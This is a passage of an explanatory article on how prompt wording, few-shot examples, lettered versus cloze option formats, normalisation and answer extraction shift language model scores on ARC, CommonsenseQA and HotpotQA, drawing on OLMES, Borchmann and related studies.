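# How prompt format, few-shot examples and answer instructions change language model scores on question-answering benchmarks

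## What goes into a benchmark score

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with their correct answers. Researchers give the questions to a language model and publish the percentage it answers correctly. Other people use this score to compare models, decide whether a model is good enough to deploy, or argue for or against new rules.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test procedure. A language model takes text, called the prompt, and continues it. An evaluator therefore has to turn each benchmark question into a prompt and then mark the model's output right or wrong. The prompt template is the fixed text and layout into which the evaluator inserts each question. Templates differ in their wording, the number of solved examples before the question, whether they include the answer options, and the form of answer they specify. Changing any of these can change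 a model's score.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that many popular benchmarks are older than the practice of prompting. Their designers often expected researchers to train a system on the benchmark's own training questions, and left no official prompt for present-day models. Later research groups have had to write their own or copy another group's. ARC, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, all published in 2018, are examples of such benchmarks.

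### Three benchmarks from 2018

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 science questions that examiners wrote for school tests, mostly for pupils between 8 and 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, sorted them with two simple programs. One searched a large collection of web text for sentences resembling the question combined with each option. The other chose the option whose words appear unusually often near the words of the question. The questions both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge (2,590 questions, 1,172 of them in the test set), and the other 5,197 became ARC-Easy. A question about what a barometer measures was left out of ARC-Challenge because many sentences on the web mention barometers together with air pressure. ARC-Challenge does include a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine "just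 by looking at it", with the options luster (the right answer), mass, weight and hardness. Nearly all the questions have four options, though a few have three or five, and options in ARC-Challenge range from 1 to 39 words.

CommonsenseQA (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has five options per question and needs no schooling. It was built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Crowd workers saw one concept, such as "river", with three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". They wrote a question for each of the three, with the other two as plausible wrong answers, and then added two more wrong options. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright "to catch water on a sunny day". The answer is the waterfall, and the other options are bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Random guessing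 gets 20%, while a majority vote of five people got 88.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Talmor and colleagues report 12,247 questions in the dataset, whereas *Beyond Language* (2020) gives 12,102.

The questions in *HotpotQA* have no answer options. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 of them by showing crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for a question that needs both to answer. One question asks for the former band of the member of the rock group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. A paragraph about the group identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and a paragraph about a different album connects Wood with Malfunkshun, the stored answer. Other questions compare two things, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, and some of these take a yes or no answer.

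HotpotQA stores an answer span as the correct answer to each question. The span is usually a name, a date or a number, and it averages 2.46 words according to *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023). The answers to the test questions are not public, so evaluators use all or some of the 7,405 development questions. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, uses 500, of which 25 have yes/no answers. Evaluators also decide what text to supply. In the "distractor" setting, the prompt contains the two relevant paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones. In the "full wiki" setting, the system has to find the paragraphs itself. Some of the questions are flawed. From a sample of 100 development and test questions, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% need only one paragraph and 2% have no answer in the text.

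### Next-word probabilities, and two kinds of model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches a stopping condition.

The same probabilities allow a measurement without any writing. Suppose the prompt is x and the evaluator wants to know how probable a particular answer y is as its continuation, where y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. The evaluator feeds in the prompt with the answer attached and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each answer token in turn:

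log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Biderman and colleagues note that a single run of the model yields all these terms at once, which makes the method cheap.

How a model continues a prompt depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a bare exam question with an answer or, just as easily, with another exam question. To make an answer the natural continuation, many templates put solved questions first and end with the word "Answer:". Some layouts still suit base models poorly. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) call it unnatural for a model that only continues text to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. The letter has meaning only by reference to the list of options above it, and a model has to learn that convention during training.

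An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer in conversation. They train it on tasks phrased as instructions (in some cases more than 1,800 tasks), and often on human judgements of which replies are better. Such a model responds to a bare question as a request. It also tends to reply in full sentences and add extra information, which users like but which doesn't match the short answers stored in a benchmark. Given the same prompt ending in "Answer:", a base model may produce a two-word answer and then continue with an invented next question, while an instruction-tuned model writes a helpful paragraph. The evaluator has to cut off the base model's output after the answer and search the instruction-tuned model's paragraph for it.

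### From a dataset row to a score

Each question in ARC's files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has four fields: an identifier, the question, the options with their labels, and the key, which is the label of the correct option. The question with the identifier Mercury_SC_415702 is about which skin surface will produce the most heat when a boy called George rubs his hands to warm them. The options are "dry palms", "wet palms", "palms covered with oil" and "palms covered with lotion", and the key is A.

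None of this is a prompt yet. Gu and colleagues would insert the row into a template like this one:

```
Question: [question]
 A. [first option]
 B. [second option]
 C. [third option]
 D. [fourth option]
Answer:
```

Evaluators choose whether to include an instruction. This template has none, but another might open with a line telling the model to choose the correct answer to a science question. Evaluators also choose between "Question:" and "Q:", between "A." and "(A)", and between line breaks and spaces to separate the options, and they choose the words that call for the answer. lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that Biderman and colleagues maintain, lets an evaluator set eleven such fields separately, according to its documentation page *Prompt Formats*. With an instruction-tuned model, the evaluator must also decide how to divide the text into the messages of a conversation.

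Few-shot examples are solved questions placed in the prompt before the one the model has to answer. A prompt without any is called zero-shot. The evaluator chooses how many examples to use, which ones, and in what order. Gu and colleagues use a fixed set of five per benchmark, which they picked by hand from the training questions so that the correct letters are reasonably balanced. The question about George's hands is the first of their five for ARC-Challenge. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used 25 examples for the same benchmark.

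A larger decision is whether to include the options in the prompt. In the lettered format (often abbreviated MCF in research papers), the prompt lists every option with a label, and the evaluator scores the model on the label it picks. In the cloze format (CF), the prompt leaves out the options and ends with "Answer:" straight after the question, and the evaluator computes how probable each option's text is at that point. The cloze format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

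Finally, the evaluator chooses the form of the answer, which can be a letter, the words of an option, or reasoning that ends in a set phrase. The four ready-made formats in lm-evaluation-harness combine these decisions in different ways.

| Format | What the prompt contains besides the question | What the program takes as the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| mcqa | Lettered options, then "Answer:" | The letter with the highest probability |
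| cloze | "Answer:" only | The option whose text has the highest probability |
| generate | Lettered options and a request to end with "The best answer is" plus a letter | The letter found in the written reply |
| cot | A request to reason step by step and end with "The final answer is" | The answer found after the reasoning |

For George's question, the mcqa format compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The model scores 1 if A, the correct answer, has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. The cloze format compares the summed log-probabilities of the four option texts. Each additional token lowers the sum, so "dry palms" has an advantage over "palms covered with lotion" because of its length, not because of friction. Here that advantage helps the correct answer. Evaluators usually correct for it with length normalisation, which adjusts each option's log-probability so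 that short options are not chosen merely for being short.

The benchmark score is the average of these 1s and 0s. On the ARC-Challenge test set, each question changes the score by a little under 0.09 percentage points.

### Three ways of reading an answer

The table does not show a difficulty that Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models. People can word the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Evaluators have three main ways around this problem.

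Evaluators can compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, as in the mcqa and cloze formats. The model writes nothing, so there is no text to interpret, and every question gets a valid answer because the most probable option counts as the model's choice. Talmor and colleagues did this with a language model in 2018. They attached each option to the question and took the most probable combination. In a second version they reworded common types of question as statements, turning "What is usually next to a door?" and the option "wall" into "Wall is usually next to a door". The method needs access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide for models they offer over the internet. It also doesn't test the text a model writes, which is what users read.

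The second way is to let the model write a reply and then apply answer extraction, in which a rule or program finds the final answer in the text. A strict rule might accept only a letter directly after "The best answer is", while a flexible one might take the last letter in brackets anywhere in the reply. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both a strict and a flexible rule to ARC-Challenge when the models reason before answering, because reasoning makes the output long. An extraction rule can find no answer or extract the wrong text. The parse rate is the share of outputs from which the rule obtains a valid answer. When it is low, a poor score may reflect the model's formatting more than its wrong answers.

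Evaluators can instead use an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question, the stored answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. A judge can accept "from India" where the benchmark stores "Indian nationality", which a simple string comparison would mark wrong. But the score then also depends on the judge model, its prompt and its errors.

### Exact match and token F1

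HotpotQA answers are free text, usually scored by comparing the model's string with the stored one. Yang and colleagues took two metrics for this from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension benchmark. Both first normalise the two strings so that trivial differences do not count. HotpotQA's evaluation script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, converts them to lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces, so "The Beatles." and "beatles" become identical.

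Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised answer equals a stored answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the stored answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Word order does not affect it. Two people answering the same SQuAD question wrote "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Not counting "the", the longer answer has four words, two of which match the shorter one. If the shorter answer is the reference, the longer one has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, an F1 of 0.67 and an EM of 0. SQuAD reduces this penalty by keeping several reference answers per question and counting the best match, but HotpotQA keeps only one. A correct but wordy reply also loses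 precision because of its extra words.

HotpotQA's script sets F1 to 0 if either the model's answer or the reference answer is just "yes" or "no" after normalisation and the two differ, so a full sentence beginning with the right "yes" scores 0. The script also deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "hip-hop" becomes "hiphop" and doesn't match "hip hop". A question with no submitted answer counts as 0 in the average. These rules also apply beyond HotpotQA's leaderboard because other software reuses the code. For example, PyTerrier, a library for search experiments, credits the script as the source of its F1 function.

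## Scoring option letters or option text

On a multiple-choice benchmark, evaluators can have the model choose between labels such as A, B, C and D (the lettered format) or between the texts of the options (the cloze format). This decision has changed the ARC-Challenge scores of some strong models by more than 25 points.

### One question in both formats

An ARC-Easy question asks which material makes up most of Earth's core, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the lettered format, Gu and colleagues list the four options under the question with the labels A to D, and end the prompt with "Answer:". The evaluator runs the model once and looks up the probabilities of the four letters. The model scores 1 if B, the label for iron, is the most probable of the four letters, even if some other word, such as "The", is more probable than all of them.

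In the cloze format the list disappears:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Answer:
```

The evaluator scores "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" separately as continuations of this prompt and takes the most probable one, usually after normalisation, as the model's answer. Each run contains only one option, so "which of the following materials" no longer refers to anything.

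Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued against the cloze format when nearly everyone used it. They objected partly to the extra computation, since a question with four options takes four runs of the model, or eight with one kind of normalisation, while the lettered format takes one. Their more serious objection was that the probability of an option's text depends on both how good an answer it is and how ordinary it is as English. If a question asks which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, for example, Shakespeare's line may be stranger English than the wrong options, and a model that has learned the play can still give it a low probability.

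They tested the objection by changing the case and spacing of the options given to Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on program code. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case lowered cloze accuracy on three benchmarks by 12.4 points on average, and lettered accuracy by 1.3. Adding stray spaces lowered cloze accuracy by 10.3 points and lettered accuracy by 0.5. The options still meant the same thing, so most of the drop in cloze accuracy was due to spelling and spacing.

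### Four ways to normalise a cloze score

Evaluators try to remove some of these effects by normalising the scores. Gu and colleagues list four common versions. Here a is the text of an option, q is the prompt with the question, and u is the word "Answer:" with no question before it.

- None: ln P(a | q)
- Per token: ln P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in a
- Per character: ln P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in a
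- PMI: ln [P(a | q) ÷ P(a | u)]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more probable the option becomes when the question comes before it.

The four can disagree completely, as in the invented example below, which gives log-probabilities for answers to "What makes the outside of a cold glass wet?" The character counts include the space before each option, as in OLMES. Bold marks the winner in each column.

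| Option | Tokens | Characters | None | Per token | Per character | ln P without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 1 | 4 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | −1.00 | −7.0 | 3.0 |
| a hole in it | 4 | 13 | −8.0 | **−2.0** | −0.62 | −12.0 | 4.0 |
| surrounding temperature | 2 | 24 | −7.2 | −3.6 | **−0.30** | −12.2 | 5.0 |
| condensed vapour | 4 | 17 | −10.0 | −2.5 | −0.59 | −19.0 | **9.0** |

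Without normalisation, "ice" scores highest because it is a single token. Dividing by tokens favours "a hole in it", whose four short words are each fairly easy to predict. Dividing by characters favours "surrounding temperature", which has 24 characters in only two tokens. PMI picks the right answer, "condensed vapour". The phrase is rare, so its probability is low with or without the question, but the question makes it about 8,100 times as probable, compared with only about 20 times for "ice". With other numbers, PMI could be the method that picks the wrong answer.

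Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the problem that PMI is meant to solve. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options, which leaves little for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

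Holtzman and colleagues estimated how probable an option is without the question by giving the model only a short phrase suited to each benchmark, such as "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA. With no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 40.2% to 45.5% on ARC-Challenge, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy.

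Gu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared the four versions on 15 base models, this time with five examples in the prompt. These are the average accuracies:

| Normalisation | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 77.0 | 66.6 |
| Per token | 46.4 | 76.5 | 65.3 |
| Per character | 47.3 | 78.7 | 67.6 |
| PMI | 49.0 | 70.0 | 68.4 |

OLMES attributes the success of PMI on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA to the unexpected words in their options, and prescribes it for both. For ARC-Easy, it prescribes dividing each option's log-probability by its number of characters. PMI does better on CommonsenseQA on average, but Llama3-8B scores 74.2% there with division by characters and 69.9% with PMI. Using a fixed rule for each benchmark therefore lowers some models' scores by a few points.

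There is also a small dispute about whether to measure length in tokens or characters. Those who prefer characters object that the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which differs between models. Gu and colleagues reply that normalisation only has to rank the options of one question for one model, so the tokenizer is the same throughout. They seem to be right. Counting characters also favours "yes" on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, because "yes" has one more letter than "no", and this raises some models' scores.

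### Connecting a letter to an option

The lettered format avoids all this because the evaluator compares single letters, but it also requires the model to connect each option with its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that the model has to predict the right phrase, such as "iron", and then map it to its symbol, such as B. Robinson and colleagues call the ability to connect options with symbols multiple choice symbol binding.

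The pairing of B with iron exists only in this prompt, and the next prompt may put quartz beside B. A model therefore can't recall the pairing from training and has to establish it while processing the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt made this point about binding in general, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites their work in its account of choosing and binding as two stages.

Robinson and colleagues gave an example of a model failing to connect option letters with option text. GPT-3 chose A when the options were "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", in that order. It still chose A after they swapped "Pizza" and "French beans".

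To compare models, they took 100 questions from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark with four options per question, and presented each in all 24 possible orders. They recorded the share of orders in which the model gave its most frequent answer. A model that always says A gets 25%, since each option is labeled A in a quarter of the orders. GPT-2 and a smaller version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-tuned model, scored close to 25%. Codex and the larger InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so an evaluator can use it to distinguish difficulty with letters from lack of subject knowledge.

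Accuracy followed the same pattern. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and 57.4% with the best cloze normalisation, whereas Codex scored 83.0% with letters and 65.6% with cloze. Further training had reversed which format scored higher. With as many examples as fitted in the prompt, Codex reached 86.1% with letters and 66.6% with cloze on ARC-Challenge, and 83.2% with letters and 78.6% with cloze on CommonsenseQA. The comparison favoured the cloze format, because Robinson and colleagues reported whichever of three normalisations did best on each test set.

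The source of this ability is less clear. Robinson and colleagues suspected a combination of model size and further training, and thought training on code might help because code is full of lists and dictionaries that tie symbols to contents. But CodeParrot, a GPT-2 model trained on code, did hardly better than plain GPT-2. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the presentation of the options influenced the answers of even models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. They attributed this to weak symbol binding, and reduced the bias by including the text of the options as well as the letters in the training objective.

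### Weak and strong models

Gu and colleagues scored their 15 base models in both formats, using the OLMES normalisations for cloze. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, lettered | ARC-Challenge, cloze | CommonsenseQA, lettered | CommonsenseQA, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 20.2 | 73.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 20.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 74.2 |
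| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 85.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 75.8 |

Guessing gives about 25% on ARC and 20% on CommonsenseQA. Eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge with letters, so an evaluator who used only letters would have judged them equally weak, but their cloze scores ranged from 31.4% to 49.7%. The clearest case is Falcon-7B, which scored 25.3% on ARC-Easy with letters and 80.6% without them. Its low score came from the letter format, not from a lack of science knowledge. The usual sign of this problem is a score near chance with letters and a much higher cloze score.

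Strong models, by contrast, do worse in the cloze format than with letters. Llama3-70B got 6.3% of ARC-Challenge questions wrong with letters and 31% wrong in the cloze format. Most of its cloze errors are therefore poor evidence of what it can do when it sees the question with all the options.

OLMo-7B and its later version, OLMo-7B-0424, have almost identical cloze scores on CommonsenseQA, but with letters the older model scores at chance and the newer one gets 85.8%. To see how the newer model acquired this skill, Gu and colleagues tracked its scores during training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. At first the cloze score rose while the lettered score stayed at chance. After about 400 billion tokens of training text, the lettered score began to climb, and it finished well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. Developers who followed only the lettered score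 would have seen no progress for a long time and then a sudden improvement, even though the model had been learning the subjects throughout.

### One model, six published scores

Differences of this size make published scores hard to compare. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge results from Hugging Face's leaderboard, from the papers that introduced Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Falcon, and from the model card, a short technical description, that Meta published with Llama 3. For Llama2-13B they found the following, to which the last row adds their own result:

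| Where the score appeared | Examples | Format | Normalisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Per character | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Per character | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Unclear, probably cloze | Unclear | 48.8 |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Probably per character | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered | None | 67.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Lettered | None | 67.3 |

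The model is the same in every row, and the scores differ by up to 18.8 points.

The choice of source also affects comparisons between models. On the leaderboard, Llama2-13B and the newer but smaller Llama3-8B are nearly tied, at 59.4% and 60.2%. On Meta's model card, the scores are 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points. Both sources used 25 examples, so "25-shot ARC-Challenge" describes either test. Both results are correct, because the models were about equally good at scoring an option's text on its own, but Llama3-8B was much better at choosing from a list. Comparing one model's leaderboard score with the other's model card score would be meaningless.

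### Questions that need the other options

Some questions make little sense without the list of options. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with the option "puppy". Puppy is the right answer if the other animals are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they are a horse and an elephant. In the cloze format, the model does not see the other animals.

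Borchmann estimated that 31% of ARC-Challenge questions and 21% of ARC-Easy questions are of this kind. The figures are rough because he had GPT-4o sort the questions in batches of 20, guided by examples in the prompt, and at least one example is faulty. It labels a question about molten rock as unanswerable on its own, but the reason given is that one can easily check each option separately. The boundary is also unclear, because questions that ask for the "best" explanation often have one option that is plainly right.

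Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93% when Borchmann put the options in the prompt. This 29-point gain doesn't depend on the estimate that 31% of the questions require comparing options. Those questions shouldn't be credited with the whole gain, since a model will get some of them right without seeing the options, and seeing the options can help with other questions too. Borchmann attributes only part of it to them. He also found that the gap between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge shrank to as little as a sixth of its former size, so much of the Challenge set's apparent difficulty for these models came from the cloze format.

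Developers seem to have noticed this before they told anyone. Technical reports rarely name the format, so Borchmann ran the models in both and checked which result was closer to the published one. Two families of models apparently changed format between versions:

| Model | Developer's score | Borchmann, cloze | Borchmann, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |
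| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7 | 59.9 | 83.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.7 | 91.8 |

By Meta's own figures, Llama improved by 35.5 points from one generation to the next. In Borchmann's figures, which hold the format constant, the improvement is 6.8 points for cloze and 11.7 for letters. For Mixtral, the published gain is 31.6 points, but the gain within one format is 8.5 or 10.8, depending on the format. His method is indirect, and published scores don't always match one of his results so closely. Gemma 2 27B's published score of 71.4%, for example, lies between his results of 65.8% for cloze and 90.0% for letters. For the four models in the table, though, it is hard to think of an explanation other than a change in format.

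The mistake can also distort claims about what models are like. Researchers had used the gap between model and human scores on Social IQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations, to argue that language models might lack social intelligence. Borchmann found that showing models the options, which the human test takers had presumably seen, raised accuracy there by up to 24 points and left the best models about 5 points below people.

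### Benchmarks that seem to favour cloze

The lettered format does not always win. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, about half of them base models and the rest instruction-tuned. With no examples in the prompt, the average accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
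| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |

In HellaSwag, the model reads the beginning of a description and picks the most likely continuation. PIQA questions are about how to do something practical, such as cleaning rust off a bathtub. Lee and colleagues propose that the cloze format suits such benchmarks because models are trained to continue text, which is roughly the task in HellaSwag. On this account, the format's advantage comes from the type of task. Difficulty using option letters isn't enough to explain it, since models that use letters well on ARC fail with them on HellaSwag.

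Their own results with added examples complicate this. Here is Qwen3-8B-Base with zero, one and ten solved questions in the prompt:

| Benchmark and format | 0 examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, lettered | 92.5 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 41.0 | 55.5 | 64.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, lettered | 85.9 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, cloze | 31.1 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
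| HellaSwag, lettered | 29.2 | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Examples mainly help the format that scores lower without them. On CommonsenseQA, they shrink the gap between the formats from 55 points to 12. On HellaSwag, one example lifts the lettered score from near chance to well above the cloze score, and the same reversal happens in all six Qwen 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more. Gu and colleagues had wondered in 2024 whether lettered scores would overtake cloze scores on HellaSwag, and Qwen2.5-72B, which they added later, scored 97.5% with letters. Many models had scored low with letters because the prompt didn't make clear that it called for a letter, not because HellaSwag itself favours the cloze format.

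Few-shot examples may affect a weak model differently. Ten examples lowered the lettered ARC-Challenge score of Llama-3.2-1B from 44.3% to 32.5%, while its cloze score rose from 35.5% to 38.2%. Which format scored higher on this model therefore depended on whether the prompt included examples.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose the format for each question. They report average gains over the better single format of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA. These gains look suspicious because the paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If that means the correct answer, and a model always picks the same letter, the classifier can choose the lettered format whenever that letter is right and cloze otherwise. Llama 3.2 1B gets 49.1% on PIQA with letters, about what a model that always picked the same letter would get with two options, and 76.7%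 with cloze. Choosing formats this way would give a combined score of about 88%, and Lee and colleagues report 88.4%. This problem doesn't affect their comparison of the two formats, which doesn't involve the classifier.

### Two very different cloze scores on CommonsenseQA

Cloze scores on the same 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions average 68.4% across capable models in OLMES and 39.7% across capable models tested by Lee and colleagues.

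Most of the difference comes from the number of examples in the prompt, as a fairly direct comparison between Llama3-8B and its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, shows. Lee and colleagues divided each option's score by its number of tokens and got 45.9% for Llama-3.1-8B with no examples, 65.9% with one and 70.8% with five. Gu and colleagues got 73.5% for Llama3-8B with five examples and the same normalisation. Adding five examples therefore accounts for about 25 of the 28 points between the lowest and highest figures.

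Normalisation matters much less. Across the OLMES models, PMI gives scores about 3 points higher than dividing by the number of tokens, but for Llama3-8B it gives lower scores.

The prompts also differ in whether they include a cue for the answer, and leaving it out probably hurts most when there are no examples. OLMES ends the prompt with "Answer:". Lee and colleagues use the bare question, such as "Unlike young people, older people can do what?", and attach the option directly. Without the cue, the text could just as well continue with another question. A single solved example shows that an answer comes next, which would explain the jump after the first one. Neither group tested the cue by itself, so its share of the effect is uncertain. It may still matter when there are examples. On ARC-Challenge, the same pair of Llama models, again with five examples and division by tokens, scored 56.8%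 in one study and 46.5% in the other. The cue, the choice of examples and the model version are all possible reasons for the remaining 10 points.

Ten of the 22 models in the newer study belong to the Qwen 3 family. They scored between 27% and 36% on bare questions, while all the Llama and Mistral models scored 39% or more.

### Choosing a format

Developers who are still training a small model have good reason to use the cloze format. Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Arabic Stable LM* for a 1.6-billion-parameter model they adapted to Arabic. Its cloze score on ArabicMMLU, a collection of Arabic exam questions, improved steadily during training, but the model remained unable to follow the lettered format. They add that lettered scores can change with the order and labelling of the options.

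The choice also happened to suit their model. In the cloze format, the chat version scored 45.5%, compared with 30.8% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and beat every other model in their comparison, including some eight times its size. With letters, a Qwen2 model of similar size scored higher than theirs. The claim "better than models eight times larger" therefore holds only in the cloze format, which is one of two reasonable ways to ask the questions.

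For a model that can handle letters, the lettered format is usually the better test. It gives the model the same information as a human test taker, which makes comparisons with human scores fairer. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a normalisation method, and the format works even when a company provides only a model's text output and not its probabilities, because the model can write the letter. Borchmann recommends it for almost all multiple-choice benchmarks, except fill-in-the-gap tasks and plain yes/no questions, where a list adds nothing. He concedes that the list may make it easier to exploit patterns in the options. A high lettered score shows that a model can pick the right answer from a few candidates, but doesn't show whether it would have produced that answer without seeing them.

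Few evaluators use the compromise format, in which the prompt lists the options but the evaluator scores their text rather than their letters. According to Gu and colleagues, its scores usually fall between those of the two standard formats.

OLMES scores every model both with option letters and with option text (cloze), and keeps the higher score. This suits a standard that has to cover models of very different strength, because it doesn't penalize weak models for being unable to use letters or strong ones for not seeing the options. It also limits the damage when a model keeps choosing the same letter, since OLMES can then use the cloze score.

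Keeping the better of the two scores favors models that score about the same in both formats, because luck in either one can raise their result. Falcon-7B, by contrast, does so poorly with letters that its result depends on cloze alone. The effect of luck is small. A score near 50% on the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and keeping the better of two independent results with that error would add about 0.8 points on average. The real gain is probably smaller, because both runs use the same questions.

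Mixing formats within one ranking matters more. OLMES places StableLM2-1.6B just ahead of Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge, with 50.6% against 49.7%, but it scores StableLM2-1.6B with letters and Falcon-7B with cloze. Falcon-7B leads by 2.4 points when both models are scored with cloze and trails by more than 23 when both are scored with letters. OLMES's rule also makes progress look uneven. The ARC-Challenge score rises by 20.5 points from OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424 under OLMES, but by only 4.8 when both are scored with cloze. Gu and colleagues mark the scores that come from letters and publish both results for the 15 main models, so readers can redo these comparisons in a single format.

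## Wording, option labels and layout

An evaluator who uses the lettered format still has to choose the instruction's wording, the punctuation, the type of label and the order of the options. Each of these choices can change the score, even though the meaning of the question stays the same. Researchers often measure the effect as the format spread, which is a model's highest accuracy on a benchmark minus its lowest across a set of prompt templates.

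### Colons, spaces and capitals

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that generates equivalent templates and estimates the spread of scores across them. It treats a template as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The program can change the descriptor's capitalization, the separator, and the spacing between fields. In a list of options, it can also switch the labels between letters, digits and Roman numerals and change the brackets around them. It never replaces a descriptor with a synonym, so the meaning stays the same.

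Sclar and colleagues did not test ARC, but their rules would allow both of these versions of the question about Earth's core:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Options: (A) basalt (B) iron (C) magma (D) quartz
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
OPTIONS - [I] basalt ; [II] iron ; [III] magma ; [IV] quartz
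ANSWER -
```

If the instruction mentions the labels, the program updates it to match them. Other rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as a line break after "Input:" when the next field follows on the same line.

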